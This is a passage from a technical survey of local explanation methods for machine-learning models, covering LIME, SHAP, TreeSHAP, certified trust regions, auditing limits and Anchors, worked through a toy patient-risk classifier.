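| Meets one condition | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Meets neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.64 | 0.64 |

A narrower kernel makes the surrogate more accurate near the input and less accurate farther away. With w = 1, the kernel is infinitely wide and the surrogate's error is the same size for every combination. With w = 0.25 (a σ of about 0.85), the surrogate nearly matches the model for the patient but is far off for people who differ from the patient in both features. The unweighted mean squared error over the four combinations rises from 0.06 to 0.12.

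The −0.64 can't be a probability, and linear surrogates often produce such values. When Burger ran LIME's standard sampling on census data, 18% of the surrogates' outputs for nearby real records fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Both surrogates in the table still classify all four combinations correctly if anything above 0.5 counts as "high risk", so their fidelity is perfect when measured on classes, even though it is mediocre when measured on probabilities.

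The coefficients also don't show how the conditions combine. Suppose the model instead predicted high risk for anyone who met either condition. At w = 1, the fit would still give 0.5 for both age and weight, and only the intercept would change, from −0.25 to 0.25. Yet being over 60 would be enough for a high-risk prediction in that model, which it isn't in the real one.

### When the bins miss the model's thresholds

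That fit used yes/no variables that match the model's own thresholds, which LIME has no access to. For tabular data, the usual version of LIME divides each feature's training values into four bins that hold equal numbers of values. To make a copy, it picks a random bin for each feature and then a value inside that bin. Each feature's yes/no variable records whether the copy's value is in the same bin as the input's.

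If ages are evenly spread from 20 to 80, the bins meet at 35, 50 and 65, so the patient is exactly on an edge. If the software assigns the patient to the bin from 50 to 65, one third of the ages in that bin are 60 or over, and so are one third of the ages outside it. Being in the bin therefore doesn't change the average prediction, and age gets a coefficient of 0. Changing the kernel width doesn't change this coefficient as long as the kernel measures distance in the yes/no variables. If the software assigns the patient to the bin from 65 to 80, age gets 0.62 (at w = 1). Weight gets 0.04 in both cases, because most people outside the patient's weight bin are heavier and also pass the threshold of 80. An explanation of 0 for age and 0.04 for weight would be useless, even though it would be a correct least-squares fit.

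Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what these bins do in general. They assumed a linear model, normally distributed copies and no complexity penalty, and derived a formula for the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. Each feature's coefficient is proportional to the model's slope along that feature, so a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient close to zero.

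The multiplier is the problem because it differs between features and depends on the kernel width and on where the input sits in its bin. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which is equally sensitive to both features, LIME gave coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, only the second coefficient vanished. As with the patient's age, this happened because the feature's weighted average inside the bin equals its weighted average over all copies at that width. They also proved that the surrogate's output at the explained input generally differs from the model's, however many copies one draws. A follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), gives a similar limit for other kinds of model and uses it to account for artifacts in LIME's explanations of a decision tree.

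### Choosing the kernel width

LIME's default width for tabular data is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, according to Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*. With yes/no variables, a copy that differs from the input in every feature still has a weight of 0.17, whatever the number of features, so the weighting is hardly local. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) also criticise this lack of locality in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. They measured the root mean squared error between the surrogate's and the model's probabilities at several widths, each time over a region of matching size. For a neural network trained on a wine dataset, LIME's error was 0.06 at a width of 0.1, 0.26 at 1.0, 0.50 at the default and 0.81 at 4.0. For comparison, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5.

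A smaller width did not always reduce the error. On a liver disease dataset, LIME's error for a naive Bayes classifier was 0.45 at a width of 0.3 and 0.02 at a width of 4.0, presumably because the classifier gives nearly the same output almost everywhere in the larger region.

If the kernel is very narrow, LIME can instead give every feature a weight of zero. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions on wine data. At a kernel width of 0.75, LIME gave an ordinary list of weights. At 0.1, every weight was zero, and at 100 the features were in a different order than at 0.75. For two inputs they examined across all widths, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output.

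Gaudel and colleagues traced the zeros to the kernel, which had put almost all the weight on the input itself. In the running example, a copy with one change has a weight of 0.17 at σ = 0.75 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at σ = 0.1. Plain least squares could still recover the coefficients from such tiny weights, but LIME's software normally uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. With 5,000 copies and a penalty of 1, the coefficients for age and weight are 0.85 at σ = 0.75, 0.02 at σ = 0.3 and effectively zero at σ = 0.1.

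Their remedy, s-LIME, draws copies from a continuous distribution with spread σ and weights them all equally. As σ shrinks, the copies move closer to the input, so the linear model always has copies to fit. For a smooth model, its coefficients then approach the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature at the input. The table gives the average R² for each method at its best width.

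| Model and data | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, diabetes | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Neural network, criminal records (Compas) | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Deep network (ResNet), engine noise (FordA) | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Deep network (VGG16), handwritten digits | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, diabetes | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Random forest, criminal records (Compas) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The gains are large for most of the smooth models. Some of the gain may come from the test itself, since each method seems to have been scored on its own neighbourhood, and s-LIME can use a smaller one. No single width suits a complicated model. For three inputs to a ResNet that classifies star brightness curves, the best widths for s-LIME were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

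Forests hardly benefit because their output changes in steps and is flat in between. The running example is also a step function. The patient is 5 years and 5 units of weight above the two thresholds. If every copy is closer to the patient than that, the model predicts high risk for all of them, and the surrogate is a constant with zero weights. It matches the model perfectly in that region but explains nothing about the prediction. If the copies are spread evenly up to 8 units either way, each extra year adds 0.046 to the surrogate's output. This falls to 0.042 at 10 units and 0.030 at 15. The model is the same in every case, so a LIME weight means little unless the reader also knows how widely the copies were spread.

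Other researchers have changed the surrogate as well as the sampling. Shrestha and colleagues draw copies from a ball around the input and fit a piecewise linear model. For the wine network at the default width, LEMON, an earlier method that changes only the sampling, cut the error from 0.50 to 0.27, and adding the piecewise surrogate cut it to 0.20. Across all tests, better sampling alone reduced LIME's error by 47%, and both changes together reduced it by 65%. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list 13 earlier variants and add one whose surrogate is a decision tree with gradual instead of sharp splits. They report higher fidelity on tabular benchmarks. More flexible surrogates are harder to read, and a sufficiently flexible one needs its own explanation.

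### Whether LIME finds the features a model uses

If a model is simple enough to read, researchers can check whether LIME identifies the right features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, restricting each model to at most ten words per review. LIME's ten-word explanations included more than 90% of the words the models used.

In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran a similar check with decision trees on six tabular datasets, averaging the weights from ten runs for each input. On diabetes data with 8 features, LIME identified 99.8% of the features on the path to the prediction. On census income data with 104 features, it identified 76%, while a version of SHAP made for trees identified 99%. They suspect that LIME does worse with many features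 because its samples vary more from run to run when there are more features.

These scores are encouraging, but they test something fairly easy. A path can contain tests that the prediction doesn't need, so a method can score lower for leaving out a redundant feature. Identifying the right features is also weak evidence that their weights are right, since the surrogate that missed all four combinations by 0.25 still identified age and weight correctly.

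### Different explanations from repeated runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021), which proposes a stabilized version of LIME, reports running the original 100 times on one prediction of a 500-tree forest trained on breast cancer data. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and their order changed between runs. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies the sampling step as the main source of this instability. Using nearby training records instead avoids random sampling, but the surrogate may then be poor where records are scarce.

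According to Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the random error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of copies, so drawing four times as many halves it. But the explanation that LIME converges on still depends on its settings. *GLIME* (2023) varied one of these, the reference, which is the set of values that replace the features LIME switches off. Even with more than 2,000 copies, explanations based on different references agreed on the most influential feature less than 70% of the time.

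Burger separated these effects using 250 predictions of a random forest on census data. The baseline explanation used copies resampled from the 150 nearest training records.

- A second random draw from the same records changed the top feature in 8% of cases.
- Shuffling each feature's values separately, which breaks the links between features, changed it in 20%.
- LIME's own sampling changed it in 90%. It also raised the squared error on nearby real records from 0.0064 to 0.0172.

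The first two changes barely affected the error. Two surrogates can therefore imitate the model equally well but rank different features as the most important, so a good fidelity score doesn't show which ranking to trust. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), replacing a numerical feature with bins also changed LIME's weights but left its R² almost constant.

Random copies can also be impossible or unusual, so a surrogate fitted to them partly describes how the model treats unrealistic records. In another of Burger's tests, 73% of copies made by adding normally distributed noise to census records broke a physical constraint, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Keeping the correlations between features made no difference. LIME's own sampler, on a different set of features, broke a constraint in only 0.2% of its copies, but a detector flagged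 36% of its copies as unusual, compared with 10% of real records.

### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the prediction among the features instead of fitting a surrogate to a neighbourhood. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among cooperating players, with the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

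Let m(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the input's values and the other features take values from a background, a chosen set of reference inputs. If there are F features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (F − |S| − 1)! / F! ] · ( m(S with i added) − m(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that the feature makes when one fixes the features one at a time in random order.

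For the high-risk patient, with the whole input space as background, the average output is 0.233 when nothing is fixed, 0.7 with age fixed, 0.333 with weight fixed and 1 with both fixed. If age is fixed first, age adds 0.467 and weight then adds 0.3. If weight is fixed first, weight adds 0.1 and age then adds 0.667. Averaging the two orders gives 0.567 for age and 0.2 for weight. Blood type never changes the output, so it gets 0. These values and the base rate of 0.233 add up to the model's output of 1.

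The total is guaranteed to match the output only if one keeps every feature. Amparore and colleagues explained a prediction of 0.72 from a model with ten features, but the base rate and the four largest SHAP values added up to only 0.67. They also turned the SHAP values into a linear surrogate and compared it with LIME's on altered copies of the same input. LIME's surrogate agreed with the model better, scoring 0.76 against 0.38, where 1 is perfect. They note that this test favours LIME, which fits its surrogate to such copies.

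A different background changes the values completely. The table uses two backgrounds, the over-60s clinic from the first section and a single average person. Amparore and colleagues say a single average input is one of the usual choices.

| Background | Base rate | Age | Weight | Blood type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input space | 0.233 | 0.567 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Clinic for over-60s | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
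| One person aged 50 who weighs 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are exact. Everyone in the clinic is old enough, so the patient's age makes no difference. The average person is heavy enough but too young, so age accounts for the whole prediction. Shapley values explain how the patient differs from the background, so a reader must know the background to interpret them.

### Computing Shapley values by sampling

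The formula covers every subset of the features. The running example has 8 subsets, but a model with 30 features has more than a billion. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact computation is generally feasible only if the model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit. For other models, software estimates the values by sampling. One approach draws random orderings of the features and averages the changes in the prediction. A single ordering would give the patient's age either 0.467 or 0.667, and the average approaches 0.567 as more orderings are drawn. KernelSHAP instead evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the values by weighted regression.

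According to Amparore and colleagues, the standard SHAP software evaluates about 2,000 subsets of features by default. This covers every subset for models with up to 11 features, so SHAP gives the same answer each time for those models. The researchers ran LIME and SHAP 50 times per input on four datasets and compared which features ranked highest. SHAP was perfectly stable on the dataset with 10 features. On the datasets with 15 to 279 features, it too was unstable for some models, although on average it was slightly more stable than LIME.

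*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP perfectly stable on two datasets where its values hardly varied between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) tested SHAP with realistic computing budgets on several datasets and models. It found that runs disagreed substantially, even about the leading feature and even for high-confidence predictions. It recommends treating a single SHAP result as one draw from a distribution.

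### Exact Shapley values for trees

TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for tree ensembles by passing information about all subsets down each tree at once instead of listing them. Its running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). This is polynomial, whereas checking a sufficient set for the same ensemble is co-NP-complete. TreeSHAP can treat each tree separately because the average of a sum of trees is the sum of their averages, but a proof that a set is sufficient has to rule out the worst case for all the trees together.

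TreeSHAP can compute m(S) in two ways. The interventional version replaces the missing features with values from a background dataset. The path-dependent version needs no such dataset. At a test on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way.

The two versions can give different values when features are correlated, and the path-dependent one can also give different values for trees that make the same predictions (*Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, 2026). In the running example, suppose that 40 of 100 training records are both old enough and heavy enough, 10 are only old enough, 10 are only heavy enough and 40 are neither. For a tree that tests age first, the path-dependent version gives the patient 0.45 for age and 0.15 for weight. For an equivalent tree that tests weight first, it gives 0.15 for age and 0.45 for weight. The interventional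 version gives 0.3 for each feature with either tree. The path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is quick to compute.

Recent work has mostly made these algorithms faster. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) encode the input, the trees and the whole background dataset as one weighted logical formula, from which they compute the interventional values in linear time. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed several algorithms on text classifiers with 24,000 to 181,000 leaves and depths of up to 100. TreeSHAP took 27 milliseconds to 1.7 seconds per prediction, the later Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87 milliseconds, and QuadraSHAP was two to four times faster than Linear TreeSHAP.

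A mathematically exact algorithm can still lose accuracy to rounding errors, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* describes Linear TreeSHAP as numerically unstable. *QuadraSHAP* tests for such errors by checking whether the values add up to the output, and counts a discrepancy above 0.0001 as a failure.

Some users train a tree ensemble to imitate another kind of model and run TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The resulting values are exact for the trees, but their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the trees imitate it. Similarly, an explanation computed from rounded weights is exact only for the rounded model.

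### Why exact Shapley values do not show sufficiency

An exactly computed Shapley value can still mislead someone who wants to know what guarantees a prediction. With the whole input space as background, m(S) is the precision of the rule that fixes the features in S, and S is sufficient only if m(S) equals 1. The Shapley formula averages differences between values of m(S), and the average doesn't show whether any of those values reached 1. Age has by far the largest Shapley value for the high-risk patient, yet the model predicts low risk for 30% of people aged 65.

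The point is clearer with a second classifier, which predicts high risk for anyone aged 61 to 69, and also for anyone aged at least 42 who weighs between 75 and 95. The two classifiers compare as follows for the same patient, who is 65 and weighs 85.

| | Running example | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing fixed | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Age fixed | 0.7 | 1 |
| Weight fixed | 0.333 | 0.633 |
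| Both fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of age | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| Shapley value of weight | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second classifier, being 65 guarantees the prediction whatever the weight, so the exact minimal explanation is {age}, whereas in the running example it is {age, weight}. SHAP gives the same base rate and the same values for both classifiers, so a user cannot tell from these numbers whether age alone guarantees the prediction.

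## How far from the input a local approximation holds

A linear surrogate can be applied to any input, but its weights don't show where it stops matching the model. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, describe a photograph that an image network labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided the picture into 11 patches, and LIME gave the two most important patches weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the patch with the larger weight visible, the network's probability was still 77%. According to the weights, uncovering the second patch should have added about 30 percentage points, taking the probability past 100%, but it added 4.

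*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends describing the region in which a surrogate is valid and checking how well it fits there. The maximum size of that region depends on how simple the surrogate has to be and how much error the user accepts.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe choosing a surrogate as a trade-off among complexity (such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights), fidelity, and coverage. They measure coverage as the radius of a sphere around the input. A surrogate for the whole model usually has to be more complex to be more faithful. Shrinking the sphere is another way to gain fidelity, but the explanation then applies to fewer inputs.

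Poyiadzi and colleagues showed on small datasets that a surrogate can change with the size of the region it is fitted to. They drew 2,000 points evenly from spheres of different sizes and fitted a surrogate in each. One model was a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents. Its surrogates were all logistic regressions with two weights, so their complexity stayed the same. As the sphere shrank, fidelity rose and then levelled off. One feature's weight was positive in the largest sphere and negative in the smaller ones. The average weight also changed sign when they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius on fresh samples, so the reversal was not an accident of one sample.

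When the surrogates were decision trees of unlimited depth, fidelity was good at every radius, and the trees became simpler as the sphere shrank. On a diabetes dataset, smaller spheres generally allowed higher fidelity with fewer non-zero weights. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore suggest looking at a range of radii instead of searching for one correct neighbourhood. A user could, for example, fix the number of weights and see how fidelity changes with the radius.

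Sokol and Flach use a surrogate tree that grows deeper until it reaches the fidelity the user asked for. They can then replace each leaf's prediction with the model's output for the image in that leaf with the fewest hidden patches. This makes the tree exact for that one image per leaf, but it can still be wrong about every other image.

Poyiadzi and colleagues got their gains by refitting the surrogate for each sphere. Testing the same surrogate on a smaller region can make its score worse. This happened in Burger's experiment, where most of the points used for fitting were far from the input and the surrogates fitted those points best.

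### Searching for the largest reliable cube

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, start from an existing explanation and search for the region in which it holds. Their method, Ecertify, only needs to run the model. It measures fidelity at each input separately:

fidelity(x) = 1 − | f(x) − g(x) |

The user chooses a fidelity threshold θ, and Ecertify looks for the largest h such that fidelity is at least θ at every input whose features each differ from those of the explained input by at most h. With two features, these inputs form a square of half-width h. With more, they form a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Requiring the threshold at every input is stricter than requiring it on average.

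The simplest explanation to test on the running example is the constant "high risk", which outputs 1 everywhere. Its fidelity is 1 for high-risk patients and 0 for the rest. The patient is 5 years and 5 units of weight above the two thresholds, so the answer is h = 5 (leaving blood type free). Ecertify doesn't have access to the thresholds and has to find this by doubling and halving:

1. It samples inputs within a half-width of 1 and finds no low-risk patient, so it doubles the half-width to 2, then 4, then 8.
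2. At 8 it finds a low-risk patient aged 58 who weighs 85. This person is 7 years younger than the explained patient, so 7 becomes the upper limit. The next half-width to try is 5.5, midway between 4 and 7.
3. At 5.5 it finds a low-risk patient aged 59.6, which lowers the limit to 5.4. It tries 4.7, which passes, then 5.05, and so on towards 5.

Each round samples only the part of the cube that earlier rounds have not already accepted.

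Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways to distribute the queries in a round. The uniform strategy spreads them evenly over the region. The uniform incremental strategy picks random centres and samples around each, then repeats this with twice as many centres and half as many queries per centre. The adaptive incremental strategy also starts from random centres, but it repeatedly drops the half with the highest fidelity around them and uses more queries near the rest, where a violation is more likely.

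### What the probabilistic bound guarantees

A search by sampling can accept a cube that contains a violation it never hit. Suppose that a share F of the sampled region has a fidelity within ε of the lowest value in the cube. The chance that Q evenly spread queries all miss this share is (1 − F) to the power Q, which is at most exp(−Q·F). Therefore

Pr[ lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true lowest ] ≥ 1 − exp(−Q·F)

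The incremental strategies have similar bounds, with F measured around the best centre. In the running example, when the search expands from a half-width of 4 to 5.5, 19% of the added region is low risk. Ten queries would all miss the low-risk part 12% of the time, and a hundred would almost never all miss it.

The weakness is that F is unknown. 10,000 queries would miss a pocket of violations that fills 1/100,000 of the region 90% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the fidelities the search has already sampled, but those samples contain no information about a pocket that every query missed. A solver's proof would not miss such a pocket, because it covers the whole region.

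A synthetic test shows that the estimate can be too optimistic. Near the explained input, the model is in effect the sum of its d features, and the explanation is 0.75 times that sum. At a corner of a cube of half-width h around the input, each feature adds 0.25·h to the error, so with a fidelity threshold of θ = 0.75 the true half-width is 1/d. For ten features and 10,000 queries, the uniform incremental strategy returned an average half-width of 0.117 instead of the true 0.1. Fidelity at the corners of that larger cube is about 0.71, 0.04 below the threshold, but the estimated bound gave a probability of 1.000 that the error was at most 0.01. An alternative bound that doesn't require F, computed for a close variant of the strategy, gave a more cautious 0.645.

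With 10,000 queries, every strategy's average half-width was within 17% of the true value, from one feature up to 10,000. With ten queries, the average half-widths for ten features ranged from 0.037 to 0.142. The uniform strategy was good enough up to about 100 features, the uniform incremental strategy did well at around 1,000, and the adaptive strategy was the most accurate at 10,000. At that size, the adaptive strategy took 88 seconds, while a general-purpose optimiser that Dhurandhar and colleagues adapted for comparison took 73 minutes.

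### Results on real models

Dhurandhar and colleagues then certified LIME and SHAP explanations of two image networks and of boosted trees trained on two tabular datasets, with θ = 0.75. The three strategies and the optimiser mostly found similar half-widths. This agreement is reassuring, although all four methods rely on sampling and could miss the same small region where an explanation fails.

LIME's cubes were typically much wider than SHAP's. SHAP usually matches the model exactly at the explained input, whereas LIME is less accurate there but often holds farther away. For one credit applicant, LIME's fidelity at the input was 0.87, but its cube was larger than SHAP's. For another, LIME's fidelity at the input was below 0.75, so it had no cube, while SHAP had one.

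The two LIME surrogates from the previous section show how much the range of an approximation depends on the threshold. The surrogate with an infinitely wide kernel has an error of 0.25 everywhere, so it holds over the whole input space at θ = 0.75 but fails even for the patient at θ = 0.8. The surrogate with the narrower kernel has an error of only 0.04 for the patient but 0.64 for people who meet neither condition, so its half-width is 5 at both thresholds.

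These regions make it possible to reuse an explanation instead of computing a new one for each case. On the credit dataset, which has 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues covered the records with about a tenth as many LIME explanations and used 80% fewer queries. But they counted a record as covered if it fell inside the cube on only the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest. When they required 80% of the features, almost no explanation covered any other record. Reuse worked in practice, with average fidelity above 0.75, but the guarantee applies to the full cubes, which contained hardly any other real applicants.

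### Why a centred cube covers so little

In the running example, the cube of half-width 5 covers 1.7% of the input space, and the best exact box covers 23%. The model predicts high risk everywhere in both, so the difference in coverage comes only from their shapes. A later section explains how to compute exact boxes.

| Region | Ages | Weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred cube | 60–70 | 80–90 | 1.7% |
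| Centred cube after rescaling both features to run from 0 to 1 | 62–68 | 80–90 | 1.0% |
| Equal-sided, not centred | 60–80 | 80–100 | 6.7% |
| Any box | 60–80 | 80–150 | 23% |

A region centred on the input must extend equally far above and below it. The patient's age can fall by only 5 years before the prediction changes, so the cube also stops 5 years above the patient's age, although the prediction stays the same up to 80. Letting the cube be off-centre makes its coverage four times as large. The prediction holds over only 20 years of age, so a cube with equal sides can cover only 20 units of weight. Allowing unequal sides multiplies the coverage by another 3.5.

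Giving the region equal sides also makes the result depend on the features' units. After rescaling, 5 units of weight are a twentieth of the weight range, and the same fraction of the age range is only 3 years.

For a patient in the middle of the high-risk region, aged 70 and weighing 115, a centred box with unequal sides would fill the whole region. The loss is therefore greatest for inputs close to a threshold, which are often the ones people most want explained. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that their search could be extended to boxes with unequal sides, though this would take more bookkeeping. For the original patient, unequal sides would gain nothing in the original units unless the box could also move off-centre.

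### Why outsiders cannot easily check explanations

Ecertify can send all its queries to the region it is testing, but rejected job applicants who pool their decisions and explanations can't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an auditor in the applicants' position, who receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's prediction and an explanation made up of a region and a local surrogate. The auditor has to estimate what share of the explanations are wrong too often within their regions.

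Evidence about an explanation comes only from other cases that fall in its region. If the high-risk patient's explanation is the cube, one in 60 random patients falls inside it, so we would need about 600 patients to see ten who do. With the best exact box, we would need about 43.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest coverage of any of the explanations. For any auditing method and nearly any data distribution, there is a classifier with simple box-shaped explanations for which an auditor with fewer cases gets a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't help, because they construct classifiers for which a handful of cases in the same region carry no information about whether the explanations are good. They also prove that a number of cases proportional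 to 1/λ is enough, using a method that tests the explanations of half the cases against the other half.

The lower bound is for a worst-case classifier. An honest provider's explanations might be easier to check, but an auditor who doubts the provider can't assume they are.

Coverage can be extremely small even for simple models. In one example, the data lie on three closely spaced concentric spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to a different class from the other two. For an input on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies to a ball around it either is wrong about at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that bound is less than one case in a billion.

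Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to high-dimensional models to audit them reliably. Being able to run the model on inputs they choose would already help a lot, because they would no longer have to wait for cases to fall in a small region. The provider would still have to state the region, which LIME leaves implicit.

### No surrogate is best in every neighbourhood

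Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods fit a linear model to the explained model near an input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. LIME and KernelSHAP minimise squared error over copies of the input with some features switched off, but they weight the copies differently. Several other methods use the model's gradient, either at the input or averaged over a neighbourhood.

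They then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let G be the set of allowed surrogates, such as linear models or other simple models, and let d(f, G) be the smallest value that any surrogate in G achieves for its largest error over the whole input space. However well an explanation from G fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). This follows because every surrogate in G has an error of at least d(f, G) at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

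In the running example, this error is 0.25 for surrogates that are linear in the two yes/no variables. For any such surrogate, the outputs for someone who meets both conditions and someone who meets neither have the same total as the outputs for the two people who meet only one. For the model, the first total is 1 higher than the second. The surrogate's errors on these four people must account for that difference, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Therefore, no linear surrogate does better over the whole input space than the one with the infinitely wide kernel.

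The theorem does not apply if the model itself belongs to G, because a single surrogate can then match it everywhere. Han and colleagues use this exception to test explanation methods, which should recover any model that belongs to G. For other models, it makes sense to ask for the best explanation only after choosing a neighbourhood.

### Whether an explanation reveals anything about other inputs

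In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a user who knows what kind of model made a prediction, for example a decision tree, and receives an explanation. They call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, exactly computed SHAP values are not informative in this sense. The values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can make any predictions on a finite set of other inputs, using leaves so small that the SHAP values stay the same. Gradients are similarly uninformative for differentiable models, because the model's slope can change right next to the explained input. Collecting any finite number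 of further explanations of the same kind doesn't help.

A rule with a precision of exactly 1 is informative whatever the depth of the tree, because every input that satisfies it gets the same prediction. Sufficient sets and exact boxes have this precision by construction. If a rule's precision is 0.99, all the inputs a user checks could be among the exceptions.

This definition is strict because it counts only what a user can conclude with certainty. A rule with a precision of 0.99 is still useful, since a random patient who satisfies it gets the predicted class 99 times out of 100. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work.

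They also prove that SHAP values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, and that gradients become informative if the user knows limits on the gradient's size and rate of change. Dhurandhar and colleagues show how such knowledge can guarantee a region for a linear surrogate without any queries. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the surrogate's by at most A, and the two agree at the explained input. At distance r they differ by at most (A + L)·r, so the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.25 within a distance of 0.25/(A + L). With A = 0.2 and L = 0.3, that distance is 0.5. The running example has no finite L, because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the thresholds. Tree ensembles in general have no finite L for the same reason.

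## Rules found by sampling: Anchors and explanations exact on a dataset

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule instead of weights. Like LIME, it only has to run the model on altered copies of the input, so it can explain models that a solver can't handle. Unlike weights, a rule shows the user which other inputs it applies to. The rule may have exceptions, though, and sampling can miss them. A related group of methods accepts a rule only if a fixed sample of inputs contains no exception to it. Such a rule is exact for the sample, but not necessarily for the rest of the input space.

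### What Anchors looks for

An anchor is a rule that the explained input satisfies and whose precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Calculating the precision exactly would mean running the model on every possible copy, so Anchors estimates it and requires that

Pr[ precision(A) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted risk of error, normally 0.05. If several rules pass, the method prefers the one with the largest coverage.

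Anchors makes the copies differently for each type of data. For a table, it takes records from a validation dataset and overwrites only the features in the rule. For a text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For an image, it keeps some patches and puts another picture behind them. In one example, an image network still recognised a beagle with high confidence when patches of the dog appeared on top of unrelated scenes. The rule showed that the network didn't need the dog's legs, for instance.

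The guarantee applies only to copies made in this way. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) tested Anchors on simple classifiers that check whether certain words are present. The rules changed with the number of times a word occurred in the document, although the classifiers ignored repetition. LIME correctly identified the words that the classifiers used. The Anchors rules presumably changed because of the sampling. If the sampler replaces each occurrence of a word half the time, a word that occurs five times disappears from only 1 copy in 32. A classifier that needs this word then keeps its prediction in 97% of the copies, so a rule can pass the threshold without including the word.

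### Beam search and bandit sampling

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Anchors therefore builds rules one condition at a time, starting from a rule with no conditions:

1. Extend each rule on the current list by one more condition that the input satisfies.
2. Discard any extended rule that covers no more than the best anchor found so far.
3. Estimate the precision of the remaining rules by sampling and keep the ten most precise.
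4. If any of these ten passes the precision threshold and covers more than the best anchor so far, save it as the new best. Then repeat.

This is called a beam search, and the ten rules are the beam. Discarding rules in the second step is safe because adding conditions cannot raise coverage. Keeping only one rule per round would be faster, but the search could not undo a poor first choice.

For the high-risk patient, suppose the available conditions are "age at least 60", "weight at least 80" and "blood type A". In the first round their precisions are 0.70, 0.33 and 0.23, so none passes the threshold. In the second round, age and weight together reach a precision of 1.00 and cover 0.23 of the input space. Adding blood type would reduce the coverage to 0.06, so the search stops and returns the two-condition rule. With a threshold of 0.65, the search would have returned "age at least 60" instead,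 which covers 0.33.

The third step uses most of the model runs. Anchors treats it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each rule is a machine, and to play it, the algorithm draws a copy that satisfies the rule, runs the model and checks whether the prediction has stayed the same.

The algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly samples from two rules: the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε (0.1 by default) above the first rule's lower bound. The version for a beam of ten works similarly, and in both versions clearly poor rules get few samples.

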